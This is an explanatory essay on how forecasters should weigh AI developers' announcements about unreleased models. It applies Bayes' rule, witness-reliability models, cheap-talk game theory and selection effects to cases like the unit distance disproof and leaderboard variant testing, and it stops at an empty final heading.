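# Updating AI forecasts on results from systems that cannot be inspected

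## What does a forecaster have to go on when the system is hidden?

AI companies often announce what a model has done before anyone outside can use it, and some of these models are never released. Forecasters who estimate the probability that AI will reach stated levels of ability by given dates then have to decide how much the announcement should change their estimates. This problem became pressing in 2025 and 2026, when many of the most striking results came from unreleased models that developers were using or testing themselves.

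In one such announcement, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number could grow only barely faster than *n*. The model found arrangements in which it grows at least as fast as *n* to the power 1 + δ, for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI published the proof, an abridged version of the model's written reasoning and a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians, but did not release the model. On 1 August, the company announced ten more mathematical advances by an unreleased model named Astra, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

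### System, result, report, artefact

A headline such as "AI disproves famous conjecture" covers four things. The system is the model with its settings and tools. The result is what the system achieved, in this case a valid disproof. The report is the developer's statement that the system achieved it. The artefacts are the model, output, code, proof or logs that an outsider would need to check the report.

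A report can differ from the actual result even when everyone involved is honest. The Cambridge mathematician W. T. Gowers first heard about the unit distance result on a video call and thought the model had proved the conjecture, when it had disproved it. A proof would have required a major new idea, and Gowers spent the evening "adjusting my world view", as he recalls in Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). An email the next morning corrected him, to his relief.

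In February 2026, OpenAI published its models' attempts at ten problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI at first thought its answer to problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. Outsiders could find the error because the attempt was public. If the company had released only a count of problems solved, the mistake might well have gone uncorrected.

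A forecaster also has to distinguish the result from the system, since different systems can produce the same result. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a set-up in which many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro work on a problem over successive rounds. Without internet access, it reached the central architecture of OpenAI's unit distance solution in 15 rounds. The comparison is imperfect because the team already knew that the conjecture was false, which may have affected how it posed the problem. Still, a reader could not tell from the finished proof alone whether one very strong model had written it in a single pass or a weaker one had found it through a long, organised search.

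What forecasters usually want to know about is capability, meaning what a system can do reliably on fresh tasks of a given kind. One success is only a clue to that, and so is a test score. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, make the point with a model from educational testing, in which an observed score φ is the sum of true ability θ and random error ε. For AI systems they add further terms:

φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

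Here s(x) is the effect of how the tester phrased the question, r(h) is the effect of settings such as the randomness of the model's output, and g(c) is the effect of context, such as the model's standing instructions. These effects do not average out as random error does. Anyone who can run the system can vary the phrasing and settings and see how much the score changes. With a hidden system, outsiders get one value of φ, under conditions the developer chose.

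Sometimes there is no artefact to examine. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They informed the US government, so a few outsiders know more, but the public has only the companies' report. The May announcement also concerned a model that outsiders could not access, but a number theorist could check the result by reading the argument. Victor Wang, one of the nine mathematicians, said that checking went smoothly because the whole argument fits in a few pages, and that fewer people might have been willing to read a longer one.

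### What announcements contain and what they omit

Most announcements contain some mix of a score, an output, a comparison and praise. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reports a score of 35 points out of 42 in 2025, from a model that OpenAI did not expect to match with a release for several months. The unit distance proof is an output. OpenAI's accompanying statement that this was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to its field is a comparison, and it depends on what counts as prominent and autonomous. "Breakthrough" and "milestone" are praise, and a forecaster can do little with them. A label such as the "critical" cybersecurity threshold, which OpenAI said Astra had reached, is more useful because it at least implies that someone measured something.

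Developers usually don't disclose a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model), the computing power spent, the number of attempts, the amount of human help or the training data. OpenAI wrote in May that it had tried its model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but did not give the size of the collection. It published success rates on the unit distance problem at different amounts of computing power, measured after it had verified the first proof. Those figures show how repeatable this success was, but not how many other problems the model failed to solve. Google DeepMind disclosed more in the same month. Its agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, according to Quanta Magazine. The 353 is a denominator, meaning the number of attempts, problems or model variants from which a developer drew the successes it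 announced.

Human help varies just as much and is easy to overlook, because "the model proved it" could summarize cases with different kinds of help. In the unit distance case, Alon and colleagues note that the internal model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, an OpenAI coding tool. For First Proof, staff interacted with the models manually during the work, and OpenAI later added examples of these exchanges to its paper.

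These gaps are typical of the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose about their flagship models. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and a middle group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 36. The 2025 index used new indicators and covered new companies, so the size of the fall is hard to interpret, but the pattern of omissions is more reliable. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque subjects. Developers tended to publish evaluations, but often with too little detail to reproduce them, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A forecaster should presumably expect even less disclosure about a model that has no users.

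### Degrees of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to a system, from fully closed to fully open. Five levels are enough for judging a claim about what a system can do.

| Who can use the system | What outsiders can do about a claim |
|---|---|
| Anyone, on their own machines (open weights) | Repeat the test, change the questions and settings, examine the internals |
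| Anyone, through the developer's interface | Try fresh tasks, within the developer's limits and safeguards |
| Selected partners | Rely on what the partners find and are free to publish |
| Outside testers | Rely on an evaluation made for a limited time on agreed terms |
| Nobody outside the developer | Check any output that the developer publishes |

Open weights give a forecaster the most to go on, but not everything. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full recipe for its training data. Open models also trail closed ones. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open, with an average lag of about four months by one estimate. A forecaster who waits a few months can therefore often test a claimed ability on an open model. But the lag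 is measured from the release of the closed model, so for an unreleased system the wait is longer by however long its developer holds it back.

A public interface was the most common form of access among the notable models of 2025 tracked by Stanford's AI Index, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). A single model can also have two levels of access at once. In September 2026, OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly while limiting its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) described OpenAI restricting its cybersecurity model to vetted users.

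How much a forecaster can learn from outside tests of a hidden system depends on the access testers get. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide that access into what testers may do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. With black-box access, testers can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words, and white-box access opens the whole system, including the ability to retrain it. Testers mostly get black-box access, for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short test can confirm that a model has an ability, but failing to find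 one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rest on public information and public products, and that where testers do see non-public material, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for audits. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper judges the upper two levels not yet feasible. The public therefore still learns about an unreleased system through a report, even when a tester has examined it. The tester is a better-placed source than a press release, but is not always free of the developer's influence.

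### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard tool for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose that it rains on 20 nights in 100, and that the street is wet in the morning after 90% of rainy nights and 15% of dry ones, because a cleaning lorry sometimes passes. Out of 100 mornings, the street will be wet after 18 rainy nights and 12 dry ones. Somebody who sees a wet street should therefore put the probability that it rained at 18 in 30, or 60%. The 20% is the prior, the probability before taking the evidence into account, and the 60% is the posterior, the probability afterwards.

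The same calculation is quicker in odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A 20% chance of rain is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, here 0.90 / 0.15 = 6. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 6 gives 6 to 4, which is a probability of 6 / (6 + 4), again 60%.

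A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the prior unchanged, however dramatic the evidence. For example, a wet street is no evidence of rain if a lorry washes the street so often that it is as likely to be wet after a dry night as after a rainy one. Similarly, an astonishing announcement is no evidence about the pace of AI progress if the developer would have been equally likely to make it whether progress was fast or slow. When the system is hidden, the forecaster observes only a report of the result, so the likelihood ratio must be calculated for the report. The ratios for several announcements can be multiplied, but each must be calculated given the earlier announcements, because two statements by one company about one model are rarely independent.

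### From probabilities to dates

A forecaster's timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. People often quote it as a single date, either the median, by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 50% likely to have been reached, or the mean, the probability-weighted average of the possible dates. A single date doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Someone nearly certain of 2032 and someone torn between 2028 and 2036 may have the same mean, but they should plan quite differently.

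In a simplified example with illustrative numbers, a forecaster believes AI will reach the milestone in either 2028 (the "fast" world) or 2034 (the "slow" world). The forecaster gives 40% to the fast world and 60% to the slow one, so the mean date is 0.4 × 2028 + 0.6 × 2034 = 2031.6. This mean reflects how the probability is split between the two worlds, and the forecaster does not expect the milestone in 2031 or 2032.

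The forecaster also estimates the probability that a leading lab's unreleased system can already do a demanding task, T. In the fast world this probability is 0.5. It is no higher because progress towards the milestone could be coming through other skills first. In the slow world it is 0.1 rather than zero, because a system might master T and still lack much of what the milestone requires. The overall probability is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26.

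A lab now announces that its unreleased system has done T.

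## How much should a developer's report move a forecast?

The evidence to use in Bayes' rule is the lab's announcement that its system did T. That announcement could also result from a grading error, a generous reading of what counts as doing T or, more rarely, a lie.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the lab would announce T with probability 0.6 if its system can do T and 0.06 if it cannot. The first number is below 1 because labs keep some results to themselves, and the second is above 0 because labs make mistakes and exaggerate. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.06 = 10. Odds of 26 to 74 become 260 to 74, so the probability that the system can do T rises from 26% to 78%. A forecaster who treats the announcement as proof ignores the 22% chance that it is wrong.

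Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. A more secretive lab that announces half as often in both cases, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.03, provides exactly the same evidence. The probability of a false announcement is hard to estimate, and few outsiders could tell a lab where it is 0.03 from one where it is 0.12. The posterior is 88% for the first lab and 64% for the second.

### From the report to the pace of progress

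The forecaster cares about T because it helps to tell the fast world from the slow one. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, gives the formula for evidence that reaches a court through a witness. Applied here, it adds up the two ways in which a report can come about, one true and one false:

P(report | world) = P(report | T) × P(T | world) + P(report | not T) × P(not T | world)

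The probability of the report is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.33 in the fast world and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.114 in the slow world. The report is 2.9 times as probable in the fast world, whereas T is five times as probable there. The report raises the probability of the fast world from 40% to 66%. Certainty about T would have raised it to 77%.

Jeffrey's rule gets to the same figure by another route. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed it for experiences that make something more probable without making it certain, such as seeing the colour of a cloth by candlelight. The forecaster works out how probable the fast world would be if T were true (77%) and if T were false (27%), and then averages the two, using the new probability of T as the weight:

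P(fast) = 0.77 × 0.78 + 0.27 × 0.22 = 0.66

The rule is valid only if the probability of the report depends on which world we are in solely through T. This condition might fail if fiercer competition in the fast world makes labs there more likely to make false announcements. The forecaster would then have to use the longer formula, with a separate false-announcement rate for each world.

Jeffrey's rule also makes it easy to count a prior twice. The 78% already includes the forecaster's prior of 26%, so a colleague with a different prior should apply the ratio of 10 to their own prior odds instead of adopting the 78%. Someone who gave T only 5% beforehand would end at 34%.

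### When the lab's reliability is uncertain

So far the forecaster has assumed a known rate of true and false announcements. Usually the lab's reliability is uncertain, and the announcement is evidence about that too. Bovens and Hartmann developed a model for this situation in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* and extended it to witnesses in a 2003 book. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) sets out the model's basic form, in which a source is either fully reliable or fully unreliable. A reliable source says yes when the claim is true and no when it is false, while an unreliable one says yes with probability *a* either way.

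Let *h* be the prior probability of the claim and *r* the prior probability that the source is reliable. A yes can come from a reliable source reporting a truth, with probability *hr*, or from an unreliable source that says yes anyway, with probability *a*(1 − *r*). After a yes, the two posteriors are:

P(claim) = *h*(*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)) / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

P(reliable) = *hr* / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

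With *h* = 0.26, *r* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.5, the probability of T rises from 26% to 67% and trust in the lab falls from 70% to 55%. The table shows how the result depends on the prior and on *a*, with *r* fixed at 0.7. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Prior for the claim | Chance that an unreliable lab says yes | Claim after the report | Trust after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.1 | 90% | 86% |
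| 26% | 0.5 | 67% | 55% |
| 26% | 0.9 | 56% | 40% |
| 2% | 0.1 | 33% | 32% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 10% | 9% |
| 2% | 0.9 | 7% | 5% |

The second formula implies that trust in a developer rises when *h*, the prior probability of its claim, is greater than *a*, the chance that an unreliable developer would make that claim, and falls when *h* is smaller. An unreliable developer will often announce a success that would impress customers, so *a* is high for such claims. It is much lower for an admission that a new model does worse than the old one, so a forecaster can usually take such admissions at close to face value.

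Critics of the assumption that unreliable sources answer at random include Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. Merdes and colleagues agree that real sources do not work this way, but defend the assumption as a way to represent a listener who does not know how an unreliable source arrives at its reports. They compare it with the philosopher Erik Olsson's model, which also allows for systematic liars. Olsson's model is also awkward, because a forecaster who starts out thinking that the lab usually says the opposite of the truth must take its announcement of T as evidence against T.

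The assumption that reliable sources never err causes more trouble for AI forecasting. Trust in the lab rises to 82% if outsiders later confirm T, but drops to zero if they refute it, because under this assumption only an unreliable lab can be wrong. That drop is too large, because careful sources also make mistakes and correct them, as OpenAI did when it publicly changed its mind about one of its First Proof answers. A forecaster can fix the model by giving the reliable lab a small error rate.

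The model also does not provide a starting value for *r*. Merdes and colleagues tested both models in simulations and concluded that neither solves the problem of establishing trust in a source from its testimony alone. For an AI developer, *r* has to come from other evidence, mainly how well the developer's earlier claims held up once outsiders could test them.

### A second source

If a second source with the same *r* and *a* independently reports T, the probability of T rises from 67% to 92%. Trust in the first source also recovers, from 55% to 76%, which is higher than it was before either report. For the claim with a 2% prior, the second report raises the probability from 10% to 40% and trust in the first source from 9% to 33%. McGrew (2025) describes this effect in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, where she writes that agreement between independent witnesses can "give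 back" credibility that one of them lost.

Two sources are independent if, for a forecaster who already knew whether the system can do T, learning what one source said would not change the probability of what the other says. A newspaper story based on the lab's press release depends entirely on that release, so it adds no evidence. A lab that repeats its own claim adds none either, unless it has run the test again. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, where an unreliable source answers afresh each time, a second yes from the same source brings the probability of T to 78%. If the forecaster trusts a source at 50% or more, a report from a second independent source is stronger evidence than a second report from the first.

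In practice, sources are usually only partly independent. The separate discoveries in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI reported would be strong evidence, but the public has only a single document that the companies agreed on together. Outside testers also depend partly on the developer if it decides what they see and what they may publish.

Outside experts can also check some of a developer's claims independently but not others. The nine mathematicians who examined the unit distance disproof could judge the argument without relying on OpenAI, but they presumably had to take the company's word on how the model had produced it. Their endorsement therefore greatly strengthens the claim that the conjecture is false, but adds much less support to the claim that a model disproved it in one shot.

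### Does surprise count against a report?

In the table, when a lab reports something very improbable, the forecaster ends up doubting both the claim and the lab. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of someone who says that the Earth is flat. The listener should then consider a flat Earth slightly more likely than before, and the speaker less reliable.

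Philosophers have argued about this kind of reasoning since David Hume's 1748 essay "Of Miracles". Hume held that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". Richard Price, a friend of Thomas Bayes, replied that people routinely and rightly believe very improbable things on slight testimony. He argued that if a witness is right ten times for every time she is wrong, her report makes the odds ten to one that the event happened, however improbable it was before.

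In *Hume's Abject Failure*, Earman uses two examples from the mathematician Laplace to show when Hume is right and when Price is. Price is right about the first, in which a witness who is correct nine times in ten reports that ticket 79 won a lottery with 1,000 tickets. Her report raises the probability that 79 won from 1 in 1,000 to 90%, and it would still be 90% with a million tickets. A mistaken witness could have named any losing ticket, so she would be unlikely to name 79.

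In the second example, an urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness reports that someone drew the white ball. The prior is again 1 in 1,000, but the posterior is only 1 in 112. The witness reports "white" whenever they mistake a black ball, and nearly all the balls are black. Hume is right about this example, at least in holding that improbability weakens the report.

Laplace added that the result for the lottery case no longer holds if the witness has an interest in naming 79. If she has bet on that number and names it whenever she reports falsely, the calculation is the same as in the urn case, and the posterior probability that 79 was drawn falls to 1 in 112.

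An announcement that a hidden system has done T resembles the urn. Nearly all false announcements about a demanding task claim success, and the lab has a stake in the outcome, so the prior probability that the system did T matters a great deal. The details of an announcement can be more like the lottery. Nobody should doubt a score of 35 out of 42 just because it is one of 43 possible scores. McGrew makes the same distinction, arguing that a witness loses no credibility for reporting an outcome that was improbable only because it was specific.

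Surprising details can even make a report more credible when several independent witnesses agree on them. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Two unreliable sources might both announce "a major advance in mathematics" by chance, but they are unlikely to both describe the same unexpected construction.

Earman concludes that for any witness, there is some story that nobody should believe on that witness's word alone, but that for any story with a prior above zero, some possible witness could make it believable. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, objects to this treatment of Hume as "abusive and merciless", but a forecaster does not need to settle what Hume meant. Raising a claim from 2% to 90% requires a likelihood ratio of 441. The lab's word, with a ratio of 10, raises it only to 17%. A short proof that several specialists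 have read line by line could well supply the rest of the evidence needed.

### When an interested speaker is still informative

Developers want people to think well of their models, but what they say can still be informative under some conditions. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows the truth and sends a message to a receiver, whose response affects them both. The message is "cheap talk", meaning that nobody can verify it and it affects the two only through the receiver's response. The receiver learns nothing if their interests are directly opposed (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Cheap Talk*, 2024). The receiver also learns nothing about ability if a company wants the highest possible rating whatever the truth, because every company would use whichever phrase raised its rating, regardless of how able its model was.

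When a company's interests only partly match the public's, its reports can still be informative, but only coarsely. Suppose a model's true ability lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand, and the public forms its best estimate from what the company says. The company would like that estimate to be 0.1 above the truth, but no higher, because a larger overestimate would disappoint customers or alarm regulators.

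The public cannot trust exact numbers here. If it did, a company with a model at 0.5 would say 0.6. But the public can trust a report that says only "weak" for a model below 0.3 or "strong" for one above. It then estimates the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "weak" and 0.65 for "strong". A company with a model at exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent. Companies with models below 0.3 do better with "weak" and those above it with "strong", so none gains by misreporting.

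The company's messages can be more precise when its interests are closer to the public's. If the company wants an estimate only 0.05 too high, three messages are possible, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. If it wants 0.25 or more, nothing it says is informative. Whenever more than one message is possible, the highest covers the widest range. In the first example, the public learns from "strong" only that the model is somewhere between 0.3 and 1.

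Lying usually carries some penalty, however. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. In the outcomes he studies, almost every sender exaggerates, and receivers expect this and discount the claims. They would discount an honest sender's plain statement too, and end up with too low an estimate. Kartik's example is a brokerage analyst who inflates recommendations for a company that the brokerage does business with.

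When lying has worse consequences, senders exaggerate less and reveal more. But some senders with the strongest results still make the same top claims, because no higher claim is available. Moderate claims therefore help a forecaster tell models apart better than superlatives do. A lab may call its model "the most capable ever built" whether its lead is small or very large.

### What a false claim costs

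Kartik lists several things that can deter people from lying: somebody may check later and impose a penalty, falsifying evidence takes effort, and people dislike lying. For AI developers, the chance of a later check probably varies most. If a false claim brings a gain G, and exposure with probability d brings a loss L, the developer comes out ahead on average when G is greater than d × L. If the loss is five times the gain, this is true whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%.

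A false claim about a model is likely to be exposed if the company plans to release the model, because users will soon test the claimed ability. A company therefore has more reason to be careful about a model it will sell next month than about one it will never release. False claims about an unreleased model can still be exposed, since employees know what happened and may talk. Exposure mainly damages the company's reputation, and the damage is greater if the company expects to make many more announcements and wants people to believe them.

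Securities law gives forecasters a limited reason to trust a developer's report. In the United States, SEC Rule 10b-5 forbids untrue or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, so a listed company takes a legal risk if it makes a false claim that matters to investors. But an honest mistake does not violate the rule, and courts usually treat vague praise as "puffery" on which no reasonable investor relies. A 1995 statute also protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies from private lawsuits if the statements come with meaningful warnings.

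The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, and the Commission asks whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. That test fits claims about a product on sale better than claims about a research model that nobody can buy, although a company may well use claims about its research model to sell its products.

California and New York have laws specifically about frontier AI developers, meaning those that train the largest models. California's law, in force since January 2026, forbids these developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). It also forbids those with annual revenue above $500 million to mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.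 The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The penalty applies to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). Legislators had weakened the bill with amendments that, according to a California State Assembly analysis, included the good-faith exemption and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

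New York's RAISE Act contains a similar ban on false statements about catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

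These state bans do not cover most claims about capability. A company would not breach either one just by falsely announcing that a hidden model had proved a theorem. It might do so by falsely stating that a model does or does not reach a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, because such thresholds concern catastrophic risk. Even then, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it in California, so reputation is probably the stronger restraint.

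All these penalties deter lies much more than they prevent honest errors. In the running example, the 0.06 chance of a false announcement includes both. Heavy penalties might remove most of the chance of a lie and leave the chance of a grading mistake almost unchanged, though they would give the lab a reason to double-check its work.

### Which kinds of claim deserve most weight

A lab could claim success at T in several ways, and some deserve more weight than others. The table gives illustrative probabilities that the lab would make each claim if its system can do T and if it cannot.

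| Kind of claim | What could show that it is false | If T is real / if not | 26% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score on a named test of T | A repeat of the test, or the test records | 0.6 / 0.06 | 78% |
| "Better than any rival at T" | A fair comparison, once people agree on what is fair | 0.6 / 0.2 | 51% |
| "We will release a system that does T by June" | The passing of the date | 0.6 / 0.4 | 35% |
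| "A step change" | Nothing in particular | 0.6 / 0.5 | 30% |

A lab risks the most when it reports an exact score, because a tester, a later user or a former employee could contradict it. A lab whose model lacks the ability would have to invent the score or make a substantial mistake to report it. The score is even stronger evidence if the lab states the test version, the tools the model used and who did the grading.

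Developers can be more selective when they compare their systems with rivals. They choose the rival systems, versions and settings, so a comparison can be literally true but give the reader little information.

A lab that cannot yet do T may promise in good faith to do it later. Missing the date does not make the promise a lie, and securities law often protects such statements. The promise does put some of the lab's reputation at risk, especially if it names a date. The most useful promise is to release the model or publish the artefact, because outsiders can test the original claim if the lab keeps it.

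Calling a model a "step change" is like sending the top message in the cheap-talk example. It rules out little except the possibility that the company itself finds the model disappointing.

When an announcement mixes these kinds of claims, the forecaster should update on the most exact one and give the rest little or no additional weight. The claims all rest on the same internal results, so the forecaster should not multiply their likelihood ratios. Even a true, exact score can mislead if the lab picked it from many attempts.

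## How many attempts lie behind an announced success?

Suppose a lab truthfully announces that its hidden model has solved a hard problem, and a forecaster wants to know whether the model can solve 30% of such problems or only 1%. If the lab tried one problem, the success is 30 times as likely at the higher rate (0.3 / 0.01). But if the lab tried 100 problems and would have announced any success, the forecaster learns only that at least one attempt worked. The probability of that is almost 100% at the higher rate and 63% (1 − 0.99^100) at the lower rate, so the likelihood ratio falls from 30 to about 1.6.

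| Number of tries | At least one success, if the rate is 30% | At least one success, if the rate is 1% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 30 |
| 5 | 83% | 5% | 17 |
| 10 | 97% | 10% | 10 |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 26% | 3.8 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99% | 1.01 |

The lab chooses which of its results to announce, which weakens the evidence here because the forecaster hears about a success but not about the failures. If the lab had said that exactly one of its 100 tries succeeded, the forecaster could have ruled out the 30% success rate almost completely, since that rate would produce about 30 successes.

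In the running example, the report that the system did T raised the probability of the fast world from 40% to 66%. That figure is correct only if the lab tried only T. Suppose instead that it tried ten equally demanding tasks and announced one that seemed to work. The probability that a given task yields an apparent success, real or mistaken, is 0.33 in the fast world and 0.114 in the slow one, as before. If the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one apparent success is 0.98 in the fast world and 0.70 in the slow one. The likelihood ratio drops from 2.9 to 1.4, and the probability of the fast world rises only to 48%.

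### Why the rule behind an announcement matters

The Monty Hall problem is a well-known case in which a true statement misleads people who ignore how the speaker chose it. A game show contestant picks door 1 of three, knowing that one door hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers a switch to door 2. Many people wrongly think the two closed doors are now equally likely to hide the car.

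But the host always opens a door with a goat and never the contestant's own door. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened door 2 or door 3, and would have chosen door 3 half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 to 1 in favour of door 2, so the probability that the car is there is two thirds. Doors 1 and 2 would be equally likely if the host had picked door 2 or 3 blindly and happened to reveal a goat.

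*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) traces such mistakes to reasoning in a "naive space", which lists where the car might be but leaves out what the host would do in each case. A listener may ignore the speaker's rule only if the message is equally probable in every situation where it is true, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. The blind host meets this condition, but the usual host does not. Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition holds fairly infrequently.

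Sometimes no rule can meet the condition. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives the example of a speaker who sees the roll of a die and says either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6". After a 1, the speaker has to give the first message, so under the condition the first message must also be certain after a 3. But after a 5, the speaker has to give the second message, so that message must be certain after a 3 too, which is impossible. If the speaker picks a message at random after a 3 or a 4, a listener who hears "1, 2, 3 or 4" should give 3 and 4 a combined probability of one third, rather than the half they would get by simply striking out 5 and 6.

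Announcements by AI labs usually fail the condition too. "Our model solved problem X" is true whether the model solved only X or also solved several more famous problems. A lab whose only success is X is quite likely to announce it, but a lab with better results would probably lead with those. A modest announcement therefore suggests that the lab had nothing much better to announce, unless it had reasons to withhold better results.

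Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* shows that a speaker's rule for choosing what to report can even reverse the direction of an update. In his example, a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and the two are equally likely beforehand. A speaker flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips whatever they showed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. A lab that publishes all its model's successes and none of its failures follows the second rule, so a short list of successes after a long search counts against the model.

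A lab can get close to the first rule by letting outsiders choose the problems, as in the First Proof challenge. Eleven mathematicians took its ten unpublished problems from their own research and allowed a week for solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten, and its chief scientist said that at least five of the answers were likely correct. Five out of ten is much more informative than five out of an unknown number. However, OpenAI could still have said nothing if the model had done badly.

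The research organisation Epoch AI also maintains a set of open problems for tracking AI systems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes results like the unit distance disproof as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. That conclusion holds however selectively results are reported, but it leaves open how often a model succeeds.

### The best of many scores

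Selection can also inflate a test score, because a developer can test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on votes by people who compare answers from two anonymous models. The operators let developers test several private variants at once without having to release them or reveal whose they were. The paper counts 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Cohere, where several of the paper's authors worked, submitted four in the same period. These counts are probably too low, since they leave out the operators' separate rankings for vision and code.

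If all 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed luck, the best score would average about two standard deviations above the true level. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the developer could publish a score about 20 points too high without misreporting anything. Much of this inflation comes from the first few variants. On average, the best score is too high by 0.56 standard deviations with two variants, 1.54 with ten and about 2.5 with 100.

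The operators replied that developers who submit fewer variants are not being treated unfairly, and that the paper's simulations were flawed because models differ in real quality. The second point is fair, but real differences don't rule out luck. If the two contribute equally to the spread of scores, about half of the winner's lead over the average is luck and would tend to disappear in a fresh test.

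A selected score can still be better evidence than a random one if the reader knows how many scores there were. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger sample with the same number of results drawn at random. When luck is normally distributed, the highest results are more informative. The best of 27 equal variants varies about half as much as a single score, because it is very unlikely that all 27 do badly and unlikely that any does extraordinarily well. A reader who knows there were 27 can subtract two standard deviations of a single score from the best result and get a more precise estimate than one random score would give.

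When luck produces very high scores more often, as in an exponential distribution, the best of many results instead varies more than a single one. In either case, the reader has to know how many variants the developer tested. A reader who doesn't know whether it was one or 27 can't tell whether to subtract nothing or two standard deviations.

### Denominators that developers have disclosed

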